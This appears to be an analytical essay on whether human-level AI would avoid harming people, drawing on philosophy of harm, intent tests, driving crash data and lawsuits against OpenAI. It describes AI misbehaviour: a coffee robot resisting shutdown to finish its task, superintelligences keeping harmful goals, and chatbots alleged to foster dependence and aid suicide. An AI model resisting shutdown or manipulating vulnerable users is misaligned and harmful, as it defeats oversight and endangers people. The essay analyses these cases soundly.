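# Whether a human-level AI would avoid harming people

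## The question and the argument from human example

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do all the intellectual work that people do. Some people expect that such a machine would not hurt anyone because it would be intelligent enough to know better. The usual reply is that people are intelligent too, yet they give each other the wrong medicine, drive into each other, and rob and kill each other. If human-level intelligence does not stop people from doing these things, it is hard to see why it would stop a machine.

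The reply works against only one version of the hopeful view. Which version depends on what "human-level" means and how strong the hopeful claim is.

### What "human-level" means

A human-level AI is one that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that a capable person can. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Both definitions describe a system's abilities but not its goals, and neither includes a rule like the First Law in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human being.

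The nearest technical term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) use it for systems that perform at or above the human level in many domains, including new ones, whereas a chess program performs well in only one. They add that "human-level AI", unlike "AGI", may suggest a mind that resembles ours. The definition above does not imply such a resemblance, since a machine could match a person at every task without having anything like a person's temperament.

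A superintelligence, unlike a human-level AI, would far exceed the best human brains in nearly every field, including social skill and general wisdom. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) compares the human level to a small basecamp low on a vast mountainside. There are billions of people to observe but no superintelligences, so human conduct is evidence about what general intelligence at our own level allows, but much weaker evidence about what would happen far above it.

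As of late 2026, people disagree about whether anyone has already built a human-level AI. In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours, and that no robot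 can match an untrained 8-year-old.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, takes nearly the opposite view. According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, he thinks models no longer lack intelligence but do lack know-how in particular fields, "plumbing", and experimentation. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, thought on 19 November that AIs capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. LeCun's point about robots has little relevance to a definition that covers only intellectual tasks. His point about twenty hours is more relevant, since picking up an unfamiliar task quickly is a large part of what a capable person can do. The argument from human example does not depend on how this dispute is settled, because it concerns what would follow if a system were human-level.

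### Three claims and one argument

People who say that an intelligent machine would be harmless may mean either of two things, and their opponents usually mean a third.

- The necessity claim: any human-level AI would avoid harming people because of its intelligence.
- The tendency claim: more intelligent agents harm less, other things being equal.
- The compatibility claim: an agent can be generally intelligent and still harm people.

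The necessity claim and the compatibility claim can't both be true, because if a generally intelligent agent can do harm, general intelligence is not enough to prevent it. But the compatibility claim is consistent with the tendency claim, just as tall people tend to be heavier even though some are light.

The argument from human example supports the compatibility claim. In numbered form:

1. Humans are generally intelligent.
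2. Humans harm people, sometimes by accident and sometimes on purpose.
3. So general intelligence does not exclude harm.
4. So a human-level AI is not harmless merely by being human-level.

Line 3 follows by counterexample. If general intelligence ruled out harm, no generally intelligent being would ever cause any, so a single case is enough to refute the claim, however rare such cases are. A competent nurse who misreads a dose shows that general intelligence does not rule out accidental harm, and a competent poisoner shows that it does not rule out deliberate harm.

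The argument from human example gives no estimate of risk. The necessity claim implies that the probability of a generally intelligent agent harming someone over some period is zero. A single case of harm shows that the probability is above zero, but not whether it is closer to one in a million or nine in ten. A single case also has no bearing on the tendency claim, which compares this probability for more and less intelligent agents. The argument therefore counts against the view that a human-level AI must be harmless and so needn't be checked, but not against the view that it will probably be harmless.

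The important word in line 4 is "merely". A human-level AI might be harmless because its developers trained it well, because it has no access to anything dangerous, or because it lacks the anger and tiredness behind much human harm. But a person who appeals to these possibilities has given up the necessity claim, since they are explaining the machine's safety by something other than its intelligence.

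A defender of the necessity claim could deny line 1 by arguing that real intelligence includes wisdom, which people who hurt others don't fully have. This is a legitimate use of the word, but a human-level AI only has to match people as they are. If most people lack intelligence in this richer sense, a human-level machine can lack it too. The defender could instead argue that AI must be harmless only above some level of intelligence higher than ours. That concedes the point about human-level AI, and there are no human examples at that higher level.

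### Fox and Shulman's three routes

The present debate began with AI more intelligent than people. Writers had worried before 2010 about powerful machines with the wrong goals. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had also raised the possibility that ethics is partly a cognitive pursuit, at which a more intelligent machine might do better. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) challenged the inference from intelligence to good conduct. It distinguished three ways greater intelligence might make an agent behave better, and argued that each is insufficient, or unlikely to work in a highly intelligent AI unless people deliberately design for it.

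One reason an AI might avoid harming people is fear of punishment and hope of gain. An agent that can foresee consequences will notice that others reward cooperation and punish abuse, and will behave accordingly whatever it cares about. But this works only if others are able to reward and punish. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) recounts a talk on the subject in which Fox pointed to how people treat horses, which can do little of either. Cannon replied that the animal rights movement is gaining influence, so the strong do sometimes restrain themselves towards the weak. That is true, but the movement is hardly a case of fear or hope of gain, and it arose among people who were no more intelligent than those who worked the horses.

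Thompson (2025), an economist, is more optimistic about self-interest. In his simple model, a self-interested superintelligence holds back from full predation under weak conditions. Competition limits how much each AI takes when people can flee to a rival, and a monopolist still benefits from what people produce when they can't. But an AI can stop short of full predation and still harm people, for example by taking most of what they make while leaving them well enough to make more.

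An agent may also avoid harming people because it has developed a lasting good disposition. In *Benevolence*, a 2012 entry on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, JoshuaFox observes that people want a reputation for good character and want to show, as far as they can make their motives visible, that their kindness is real. An agent with the same aims may do best by actually becoming kind, since a settled disposition is easier to show than to fake. This benefit, too, comes from other people's cooperation, so an agent that doesn't need their cooperation doesn't gain it.

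The remaining route is for the AI to value human welfare for its own sake. People sometimes behave well at first for their own advantage and later come to care about others for their own sake, a shift that JoshuaFox credits Kant with describing. JoshuaFox thinks this shift is unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI, because changing its goals would make its present ones less likely to be achieved, which gives it a reason to keep them. Dung likewise predicts in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that a superintelligence with goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good it was at moral judgement. This view rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

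Cannon found this part of Fox's case weak. Natural minds, and even existing computer programs, have competing goals and shift between them depending on the context, and he doubted that anything too rigid to do this would count as superintelligent. His doubt about rigidity is fair, but it gives no reason to think that a flexible mind's goals would drift towards kindness in particular. Cannon himself agreed with Fox that nobody should count on benevolence emerging on its own.

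JoshuaFox concedes that an AI benefits from being benevolent when humans are roughly as powerful as it is. Fear and hope might then restrain a human-level AI about as well as they restrain people, considerably but not completely. But equal intelligence does not necessarily mean equal power. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that developers could copy such systems cheaply, so one human-level AI might soon become a great many.

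### Do people expect a cleverer machine to be a better one?

The hopeful view matters more if it tempts ordinary people and not only a few philosophers. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether ordinary people infer morality from intelligence. The main article reports five studies with a total of 2,514 participants, all recruited online in the UK, and the psychologists registered each study's plan in advance. Participants read about an AI, "OmegaAI", or a man, "Tom". In some versions, the agent had either high or low intelligence. In others, the agent began with low intelligence, which was then sharply raised by a breakthrough in machine learning for OmegaAI or in medicine for Tom.

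From Study 2a on, Myers and Everett told participants to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They also distinguished moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining judgements) from moral motivation (concern to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). The distinction matters because an AI that predicts better will probably know more about which things people count as wrong, but it's a much bigger step to suppose that it will care about avoiding those things.

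| Study | Participants | What participants compared or rated | Effect of higher intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | Separate groups read about a high or a low agent | Morality higher, partial η² = 0.11 |
| 1b | 739 | The same agent before and after a boost | Morality up by 0.22 on a 7-point scale; the rise was 0.89 larger for the AI than for the human |
| 2a | 353 | Separate groups, with the goal-achieving definition | Competence, partial η² = 0.50; motivation, partial η² = 0.16 |
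| 2b | 362 | Before and after a boost, same definition | Motivation up, d = 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for the human |
| 3 | 365 | How much the boost itself would change each trait | For the AI, competence d = 1.25 and motivation d = 0.92 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the manipulation, after excluding variation due to the other factors. d is the difference between two means, measured in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. In Studies 1a and 1b, about half the participants read about a change in morality instead of intelligence, so the figures for those studies are based on fewer people than the totals suggest.

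People expect a machine that is better at achieving its goals to have nicer goals, and in Study 2b they expected this more of the AI than of Tom. But they did not conclude that the machine was safe. In Study 3, they thought the boost would make the AI both more trustworthy (d = 0.78) and more dangerous (d = 0.46). In the other main studies, the boost did not change how dangerous they thought the AI was, except in Study 2b, where they thought it slightly less dangerous.

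The four pilot studies, with 1,399 participants in total, found effects in the same direction as the main results, though mostly smaller. In Pilot A, Myers and Everett had 331 people read either that experts thought AI would surpass human intelligence or that they thought it never would. Reading that AI would surpass human intelligence raised its expected morality from 2.57 to 3.20 out of 7 (d = 0.48), but these readers still expected AI to be less moral than the average human. In Pilot C, with 362 people, a boost in intelligence raised the rating only from 3.22 to 3.46 (d = 0.22). Pilot B found a larger effect (d = 0.63), but its intelligent AI had just helped to find a vaccine, and this good deed may also have raised the rating. Participants seem to hold the tendency claim, fairly loosely, rather than the necessity claim.

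These ratings of short written descriptions by British participants are evidence about people's expectations, not about how machines behave. People may not expect the same of every kind of enhanced mind. Myers and Everett cite earlier work in which people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when it came from a brain enhancement. They also grant that the tendency claim has some support at present, since more capable AI models tend to match human moral judgements better, but they attribute this largely to developers' work on safety training. If they are right, a public that credits intelligence instead may see less need to pay for that training.

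## What counts as harming someone, by accident or on purpose

One clear case of harm is enough for the argument from human example. Counting harms, or comparing the harms people cause with the harms machines cause, also requires a definition of harm.

To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. That world differs from ours only as much as the event's absence requires.

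Rival accounts drop this comparison. On the historical account, harming people means leaving them worse off than they were before. But a thief who steals a cheque from the post harms the victim without leaving them poorer than they were the day before. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, describes Seana Shiffrin's non-comparative account, on which a harm is a condition that clashes badly enough with a person's will. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object to non-comparative accounts that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though having the remaining half is not bad.

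### Three hard cases

A surgeon who removes a tumour wounds the patient and leaves them in pain, but the operation does not harm them overall if the tumour would otherwise have killed them. Whether someone was harmed also depends on which event is being judged. A surgeon who leaves a swab inside the patient harms them by leaving it there, even if the operation saves their life. In Shiffrin's example, a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. Shiffrin thinks the rescuer harmed her, because it was possible to save her without breaking it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reply that reasonable people might disagree about whether a gentler rescue was possible, and about whether a drowning woman could expect anything better than surviving.

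Suppose a passer-by sees a stranger dying and does nothing. The stranger would have been better off with help, so the comparative account seems to imply that the passer-by harmed them, as did everyone else who could have helped. Richens and colleagues avoid this by letting the baseline vary. They compare a passer-by who has no duty of care with someone who does nothing, so the passer-by did no harm, though failing to benefit the stranger may still be reprehensible. But they compare a doctor who neglects a patient with one who follows the guidelines, so the neglect counts as harm.

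This means the account is not purely factual. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than people do, but overlooks one operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the result with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital might reply that using the system was the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy count. The two sides agree on every fact but disagree about what the patient was entitled to expect.

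The comparative account of harm has the most difficulty with cases where a second cause was about to do the same damage. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that has to tell a camp of refugees from a camp of rebels who are about to kill them all. It bombs the refugees by mistake. The drone surely harmed them, yet they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, because the rebels would have killed them anyway. We don't usually excuse people on the grounds that someone else would have done the same thing. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, notes that this difficulty has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the notion of harm.

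Rejecting counterfactual accounts of harm because of special cases seems an overreaction. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, himself a critic of these accounts, thinks such objections have limited force. They have no force against the argument from human example, because a nurse who misreads a dose and a poisoner both harm their victims on any of these accounts.

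### Two formal definitions

Richens and colleagues, like Beckers and colleagues, express the comparison mathematically using a causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on the others. The equations let us change one variable, such as the treatment, and work out what would have happened to the same patient.

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, such as giving no treatment. When an action has led to outcome y, the harm is

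harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

where y\* is each outcome that the default action might have had, P(y\*) is the probability of that outcome given what did happen, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The max(0, …) term keeps only the outcomes in which the default would have been better, so a benefit to one patient cannot cancel a harm to another.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills 50 of every 100 untreated patients, while the other 50 recover. Treatment A cures 60% of those who would have died and hurts nobody, so 50 + 30 = 80 recover. Treatment B cures 80% of all patients and kills the other 20%. An agent that counts only recoveries would rate A and B equally. But B harms 10 patients whom A would not, because 10 of the 20 it kills would have recovered untreated.

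The figure of 10 is correct only if the fatal reaction to B is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would have died. If it occurred only among patients who would have died anyway, B would harm nobody. If it occurred only among those who would have recovered, B would harm 20. 80 patients recover in every case, so data on recoveries alone can't show how much harm B does.

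An agent that maximises recoveries can pick B without failing at its objective. A more intelligent agent with the same objective would predict recoveries more accurately but would still be indifferent between the treatments. Richens and colleagues propose scoring each action by U − λh instead, where U is the utility, h is the harm and λ is the weight the agent gives to not causing it. If recovery is worth 1, death is worth 0 and λ is 1, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7.

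A simpler remedy would be to penalize deaths that follow treatment B, but this works only while the facts stay the same. Richens and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for any objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, some change in the environment would make needless harm an optimal choice, even if the agent retrained afterwards. Ignoring harm can also cause much more of it for little benefit. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but the drug's effect by only 2%.

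Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default level and the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their definition of causation lets them hold some facts fixed, such as the fact that the rebels in the drone case did not kill the refugees, because the drone killed them first. With that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing harmed them. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by counting the bombing's direct effect on the refugees but not its effect on what the rebels did.

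The two definitions give different answers about the treatments. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, find that both of them do harm.

| Of 100 patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16 | 20 |

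The 16 are patients who die after treatment A and would have lived after treatment B. The 20 are all the patients B kills, including the 10 the disease would have killed anyway.

Richens and colleagues reply that people don't normally call a medicine harmful just because another one would have suited some patients better. That is true as long as doctors can't tell which patients those are. But Richens and colleagues grant that a doctor who could tell might have to give each patient the best treatment available. A machine that predicts much better than doctors is closer to being able to tell, so we might hold it responsible for harms that we would not blame on a doctor.

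Each group also has a counterexample to the other's definition. In the one from Beckers and colleagues, a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the illness. They object that if the standard drug is the default action, the definition from Richens and colleagues implies that the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the natural comparison here is giving no drug. In their counterexample, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition from Beckers and colleagues therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, which is hard to believe.

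The freedom to hold facts fixed seems to need some limit. But an analyst who chooses the default action and which effects to leave out also has plenty of room to reach the answer they want.

### Grades of blame

Two people can do the same harm and deserve very different amounts of blame. Criminal law grades blame by state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a template on which many American states have drawn, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Below these is the accident for which the agent deserves no blame. Suppose that a nurse gives a patient a fatal injection:

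- Purpose: the nurse wants the patient to die.
- Knowledge: the nurse only wants the patient to be quiet, but is practically certain that the dose will kill.
- Recklessness: the nurse knows that it is dangerous to skip the dose check, and skips it to finish early.
- Negligence: the nurse doesn't notice that the drug is stronger than usual, though a careful nurse would have.
- Blameless accident: the nurse checks everything, but the factory put the wrong drug in the vial.

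Accidental harm can still be somebody's fault. If a nurse causes a patient's death through recklessness, negligence or blameless accident, the harm is accidental in all three cases, because the nurse neither aimed at the death nor accepted it as a side effect of pursuing another goal. A reckless nurse accepts a risk of death, but not the death itself.

Harm is deliberate when the agent chooses it as an end or a means. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. The loss of the car is a side effect. If the insurance had been on the car, destroying it would have been a means, and if Bob had simply hated Alice, it might have been an end.

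In the original story, the loss of the car is neither accidental nor strictly deliberate. Bob accepted the loss, but it did not serve his purpose. Lawyers speak of indirect intent when a side effect is almost certain. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the legal literature, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the plane, and indirectly intends to murder the people on board. Many moral philosophers think it is worse to use harm as a means than to cause the same harm as a side effect, but the passengers die in either case. An agent can harm people in this way without ill will if it pursues a goal with too little concern for what else happens.

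### Whether a machine can intend harm

Purpose and knowledge are states of mind, and a machine may not experience anything. If deliberate harm requires experience, a machine without it can only do harm unintentionally, as a falling tree does.

Ward and colleagues define intention in a way that avoids this question. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring the outcome about. In practice, the test is whether the agent would still have acted if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. Bob would not burn down his garage if the insurer were going to pay him regardless, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were already going to the scrapyard, so he did not intend to destroy the car. When an agent has several reasons, none of which is enough alone, the test uses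 the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed anyway, would remove its reason to act.

The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has to find beans, work the machine and stop people from switching it off before it finishes. If nobody were going to switch it off, it would not resist. So it intends to resist, but only to get the coffee. Resisting is an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal.

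Intention depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues repeat a well-known story about Louis, who is on his way to kill his uncle when he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but not intentionally.

Since nobody can easily read a machine's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that relies on behaviour alone, checking whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what best serves its goals and changes course only when it gains from the change. They apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of a program that had learned the game this way, it ignored the coin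 and carried on to the right. So it had not intended to get the coin, even though it had collected coins throughout its training. A program that had trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana, but kept going if the user mentioned an apple. Another example is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. When the only way to secure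 an outcome is to tell the model about it, it is hard to avoid changing anything else.

The test also detects only direct intent. A machine that burned down garages with no regard for the cars nearby would not count as intending to destroy the cars. Finding out whether it knew what would happen to them would require examining its predictions separately.

A more basic objection is that none of this is real intent. A thermostat stops heating once a room is warm, whatever warmed it, so by this test it too seems to intend to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, but think it is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents. They also cite Murray Shanahan's warning against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to AI systems. If intent requires understanding the act or feeling a wish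 to do it, a system could pass the test and only behave as if it had intentions.

Whether a machine experiences anything may matter a great deal for blame. It makes little sense to resent a machine that experiences nothing, and the people who built or used it may deserve the blame instead. Experience matters much less for predicting harm. If a coffee robot disables its off switch to finish making coffee, it will probably look for another way to stay on after someone repairs the switch, while a robot that broke the switch by bumping into it won't. This difference is a good reason to call the first robot's act deliberate, whether or not the robot feels anything.

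The objection doesn't support the necessity claim either. If machines can't have real intentions, then no human-level AI will ever harm anyone deliberately, but that will be because it lacks experience, however intelligent it is, and it could still do everything that a poisoner does.

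## Accidental harm and why skill does not remove it

Even a human-level AI that wants nobody to get hurt, never gets angry or tired, and always tries to help can hurt people by accident. It doesn't know everything about the people it deals with and can't think forever before acting, so it has to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. Greater skill makes accidents rarer. But a sensible agent stops adding precautions before the risk reaches zero, because at some point more precautions would do people more harm than good.

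### When a risk is worth taking

Suppose that an act brings a benefit of size B and has a probability p of causing a harm of size H. On average it does B − pH of good, so it is worth doing when

p < B / H

Suppose a painkiller spares a patient a week of severe pain but very occasionally causes a fatal reaction. If death is 100,000 times as bad as the week of pain, a doctor should prescribe the drug when the risk of death is below 1 in 100,000. A doctor who follows this rule with enough patients will probably kill one eventually, without having been careless or unkind.

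Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to help, so they would give H extra weight, as Richens and colleagues do with λ. Doubling the weight halves the acceptable risk, to 1 in 200,000. The acceptable risk reaches zero only if harm has infinite weight, and then the doctor can't prescribe anything. The rule is also less convincing when one person gets the benefit and another bears the risk, as when a driver hurries past a school. A fair agent would accept less risk there, but an agent that could never impose risk on others couldn't drive at all.

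The agent also has to estimate p, and better estimates take time. If a paramedic spends ten minutes ruling out a rare allergy, the patient may die during the delay. A more intelligent paramedic might need only two minutes, but would still have to decide when to stop checking.

### Small risks at scale

If each of n acts independently has probability p of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is

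1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each act has a one in a million chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in a million acts is about 63%. A person who does 20 such acts a day would need 137 years to reach a million, and would probably retire without an accident. A popular AI system with the same level of skill might do 100 million in a day, and would then cause about 100 accidents a day. To keep the chance of any accident in a million acts below 1%, the chance per act would have to be below about one in a hundred million.

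The average of 100 a day holds whether or not the accidents are independent, but the 63% assumes that they are. Copies of one program don't fail independently, because they share the same flaws. They might run for months without trouble and then all make the same mistake on the same day. Machines can also do a lot of damage before anyone steps in. The physicist Matthew Fox recalls in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that a trading algorithm cost the Knight Capital Group $460 million in 45 minutes.

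Greater skill can also lead people to use a model more. If a new model is one-tenth as likely to cause an accident per use but people use it twenty times as much, accidents double. This may still be worthwhile if the model does enough good, or if it replaces people who would have caused more accidents.

A company that runs such a system knows roughly how many people it will hurt next year, but not which ones. The system causes each harm by accident. The company's position is harder to classify, but in the Model Penal Code's terms it looks closer to knowledge than to negligence, because the company has accepted about 100 harms a day in order to provide its service. People who build roads have long been in the same position.

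### Accidents on the road

Driving is the most familiar example of competent people taking a small risk many times. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). Drinking and recklessness explain some of these deaths, but sober, careful drivers crash too. The death rate fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, even though the world gained more than a billion motor vehicles. Drivers probably did not become much more intelligent in that time. WHO credits countries that invested in safer road systems, and recommends designing roads, vehicles and speed limits on the assumption that people will always make mistakes.

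The record of self-driving cars can show how much a large gain in driving skill reduces accidents, in a field where engineers have had years of practice and can easily tell when something has gone wrong. It can't show how safe a human-level AI would be, because a driving system is not a general intelligence.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove with nobody in the driver's seat. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo, which lists this paper among its own safety research, has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026.

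| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, and include crashes that were someone else's fault. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's counts but treat the human rate as exact, which it isn't. For example, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because drivers don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

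A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, also found a large reduction, but a smaller one. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the side of the car. By this test, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. This estimate is based on only 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and results varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was relatively little data.

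Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but they were hit from behind only 40% less often, because they still share the road with worse drivers. In Waymo's more recent data, 88 of the 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Waymo's cars therefore caused fewer than 183 injury crashes.

Some of the reduction in injuries also comes from driverless cars often having no passengers to hurt. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes were unoccupied. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only occupied cars are counted, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. If the same adjustment applied to Waymo's injury crashes, which is a rough assumption,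 the reduction would be about 72% instead of 82%. Dropping the correction for unreported human crashes as well would still leave a reduction of nearly 60%.

Waymo compares its cars with all the human drivers in an area, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A machine that drove only as well as an attentive, sober person would still be safer than that group on average. Nobody can calculate the crash rate of attentive, sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from greater skill and how much from never being drunk or tired.

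The serious cases are few, but they involve mistakes one would expect from an agent that knows only part of its situation. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Pulling over after a collision is usually safe. A Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating. Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes involving any company's highly automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024.

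The driving data support something like the tendency claim for accidents, since the better driver hurts fewer people, but they also show how much harm can remain. People drove about 222 billion miles in the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied. At Waymo's latest rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that much driving would involve about 149,000 injury crashes. The number would be lower, but not zero, if the other cars were also Waymos.

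### Injury claims against chatbots

General-purpose chatbots are more like a human-level AI than driving systems are, but there is much less good evidence about the harm they do. Conversations have no equivalent of a crash rate, and much of the public information comes from lawsuits, where plaintiffs make claims before a court has tested them.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises their complaint in Raine v. OpenAI. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT made Adam psychologically dependent on it, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, and gave him explicit instructions. It also alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, while the conversations continued.

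OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT and says he broke its terms of service, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It also says he told ChatGPT he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The logs OpenAI cites are sealed, so the public can't check these claims. Hindustan Times' November 2026 round-up, *From murders to suicides*, gives the family's allegations and OpenAI's denial but no verdict.

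Another pair of lawsuits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate and hers each allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge allowed his estate's case to continue in April 2026. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the two lawsuits overlapped too much, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. His mother's estate is suing in a California state court, which has combined its case with a dozen others.

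Three more lawsuits followed in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide that April. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's account. They say that he first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, and that over three months it steered him towards nihilism. They say that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, that it alerted nobody, and that police investigators identified the conversations as a contributing factor. The other two plaintiffs allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

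A lawsuit can also make claims that prosecutors lacked the evidence to pursue. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had already dropped the attempted murder charge against her for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times.

The parties in the Raine case dispute whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. OpenAI does not dispute that he had these conversations or that he died. Causation depends on the comparison that defines harm, which is whether he would have been better off if ChatGPT had answered differently. If a court finds that he would have been, the harm could still be accidental, even if OpenAI was negligent. But according to IT-Online, the October claims include deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide.

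Even on the family's account, the early part of the Habib case shows why skill reduces such risks but doesn't remove them. A conversation about Marcus Aurelius is harmless for almost everyone who asks about him. A chatbot that treated every such reader as suicidal would be useless and insulting, so it has to wait for some sign of danger and will sometimes wait too long. A direct question about suicide is a much clearer sign, so if the chatbot did nothing useful after that, a lack of information doesn't explain the failure.

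### Consistent and erratic mistakes

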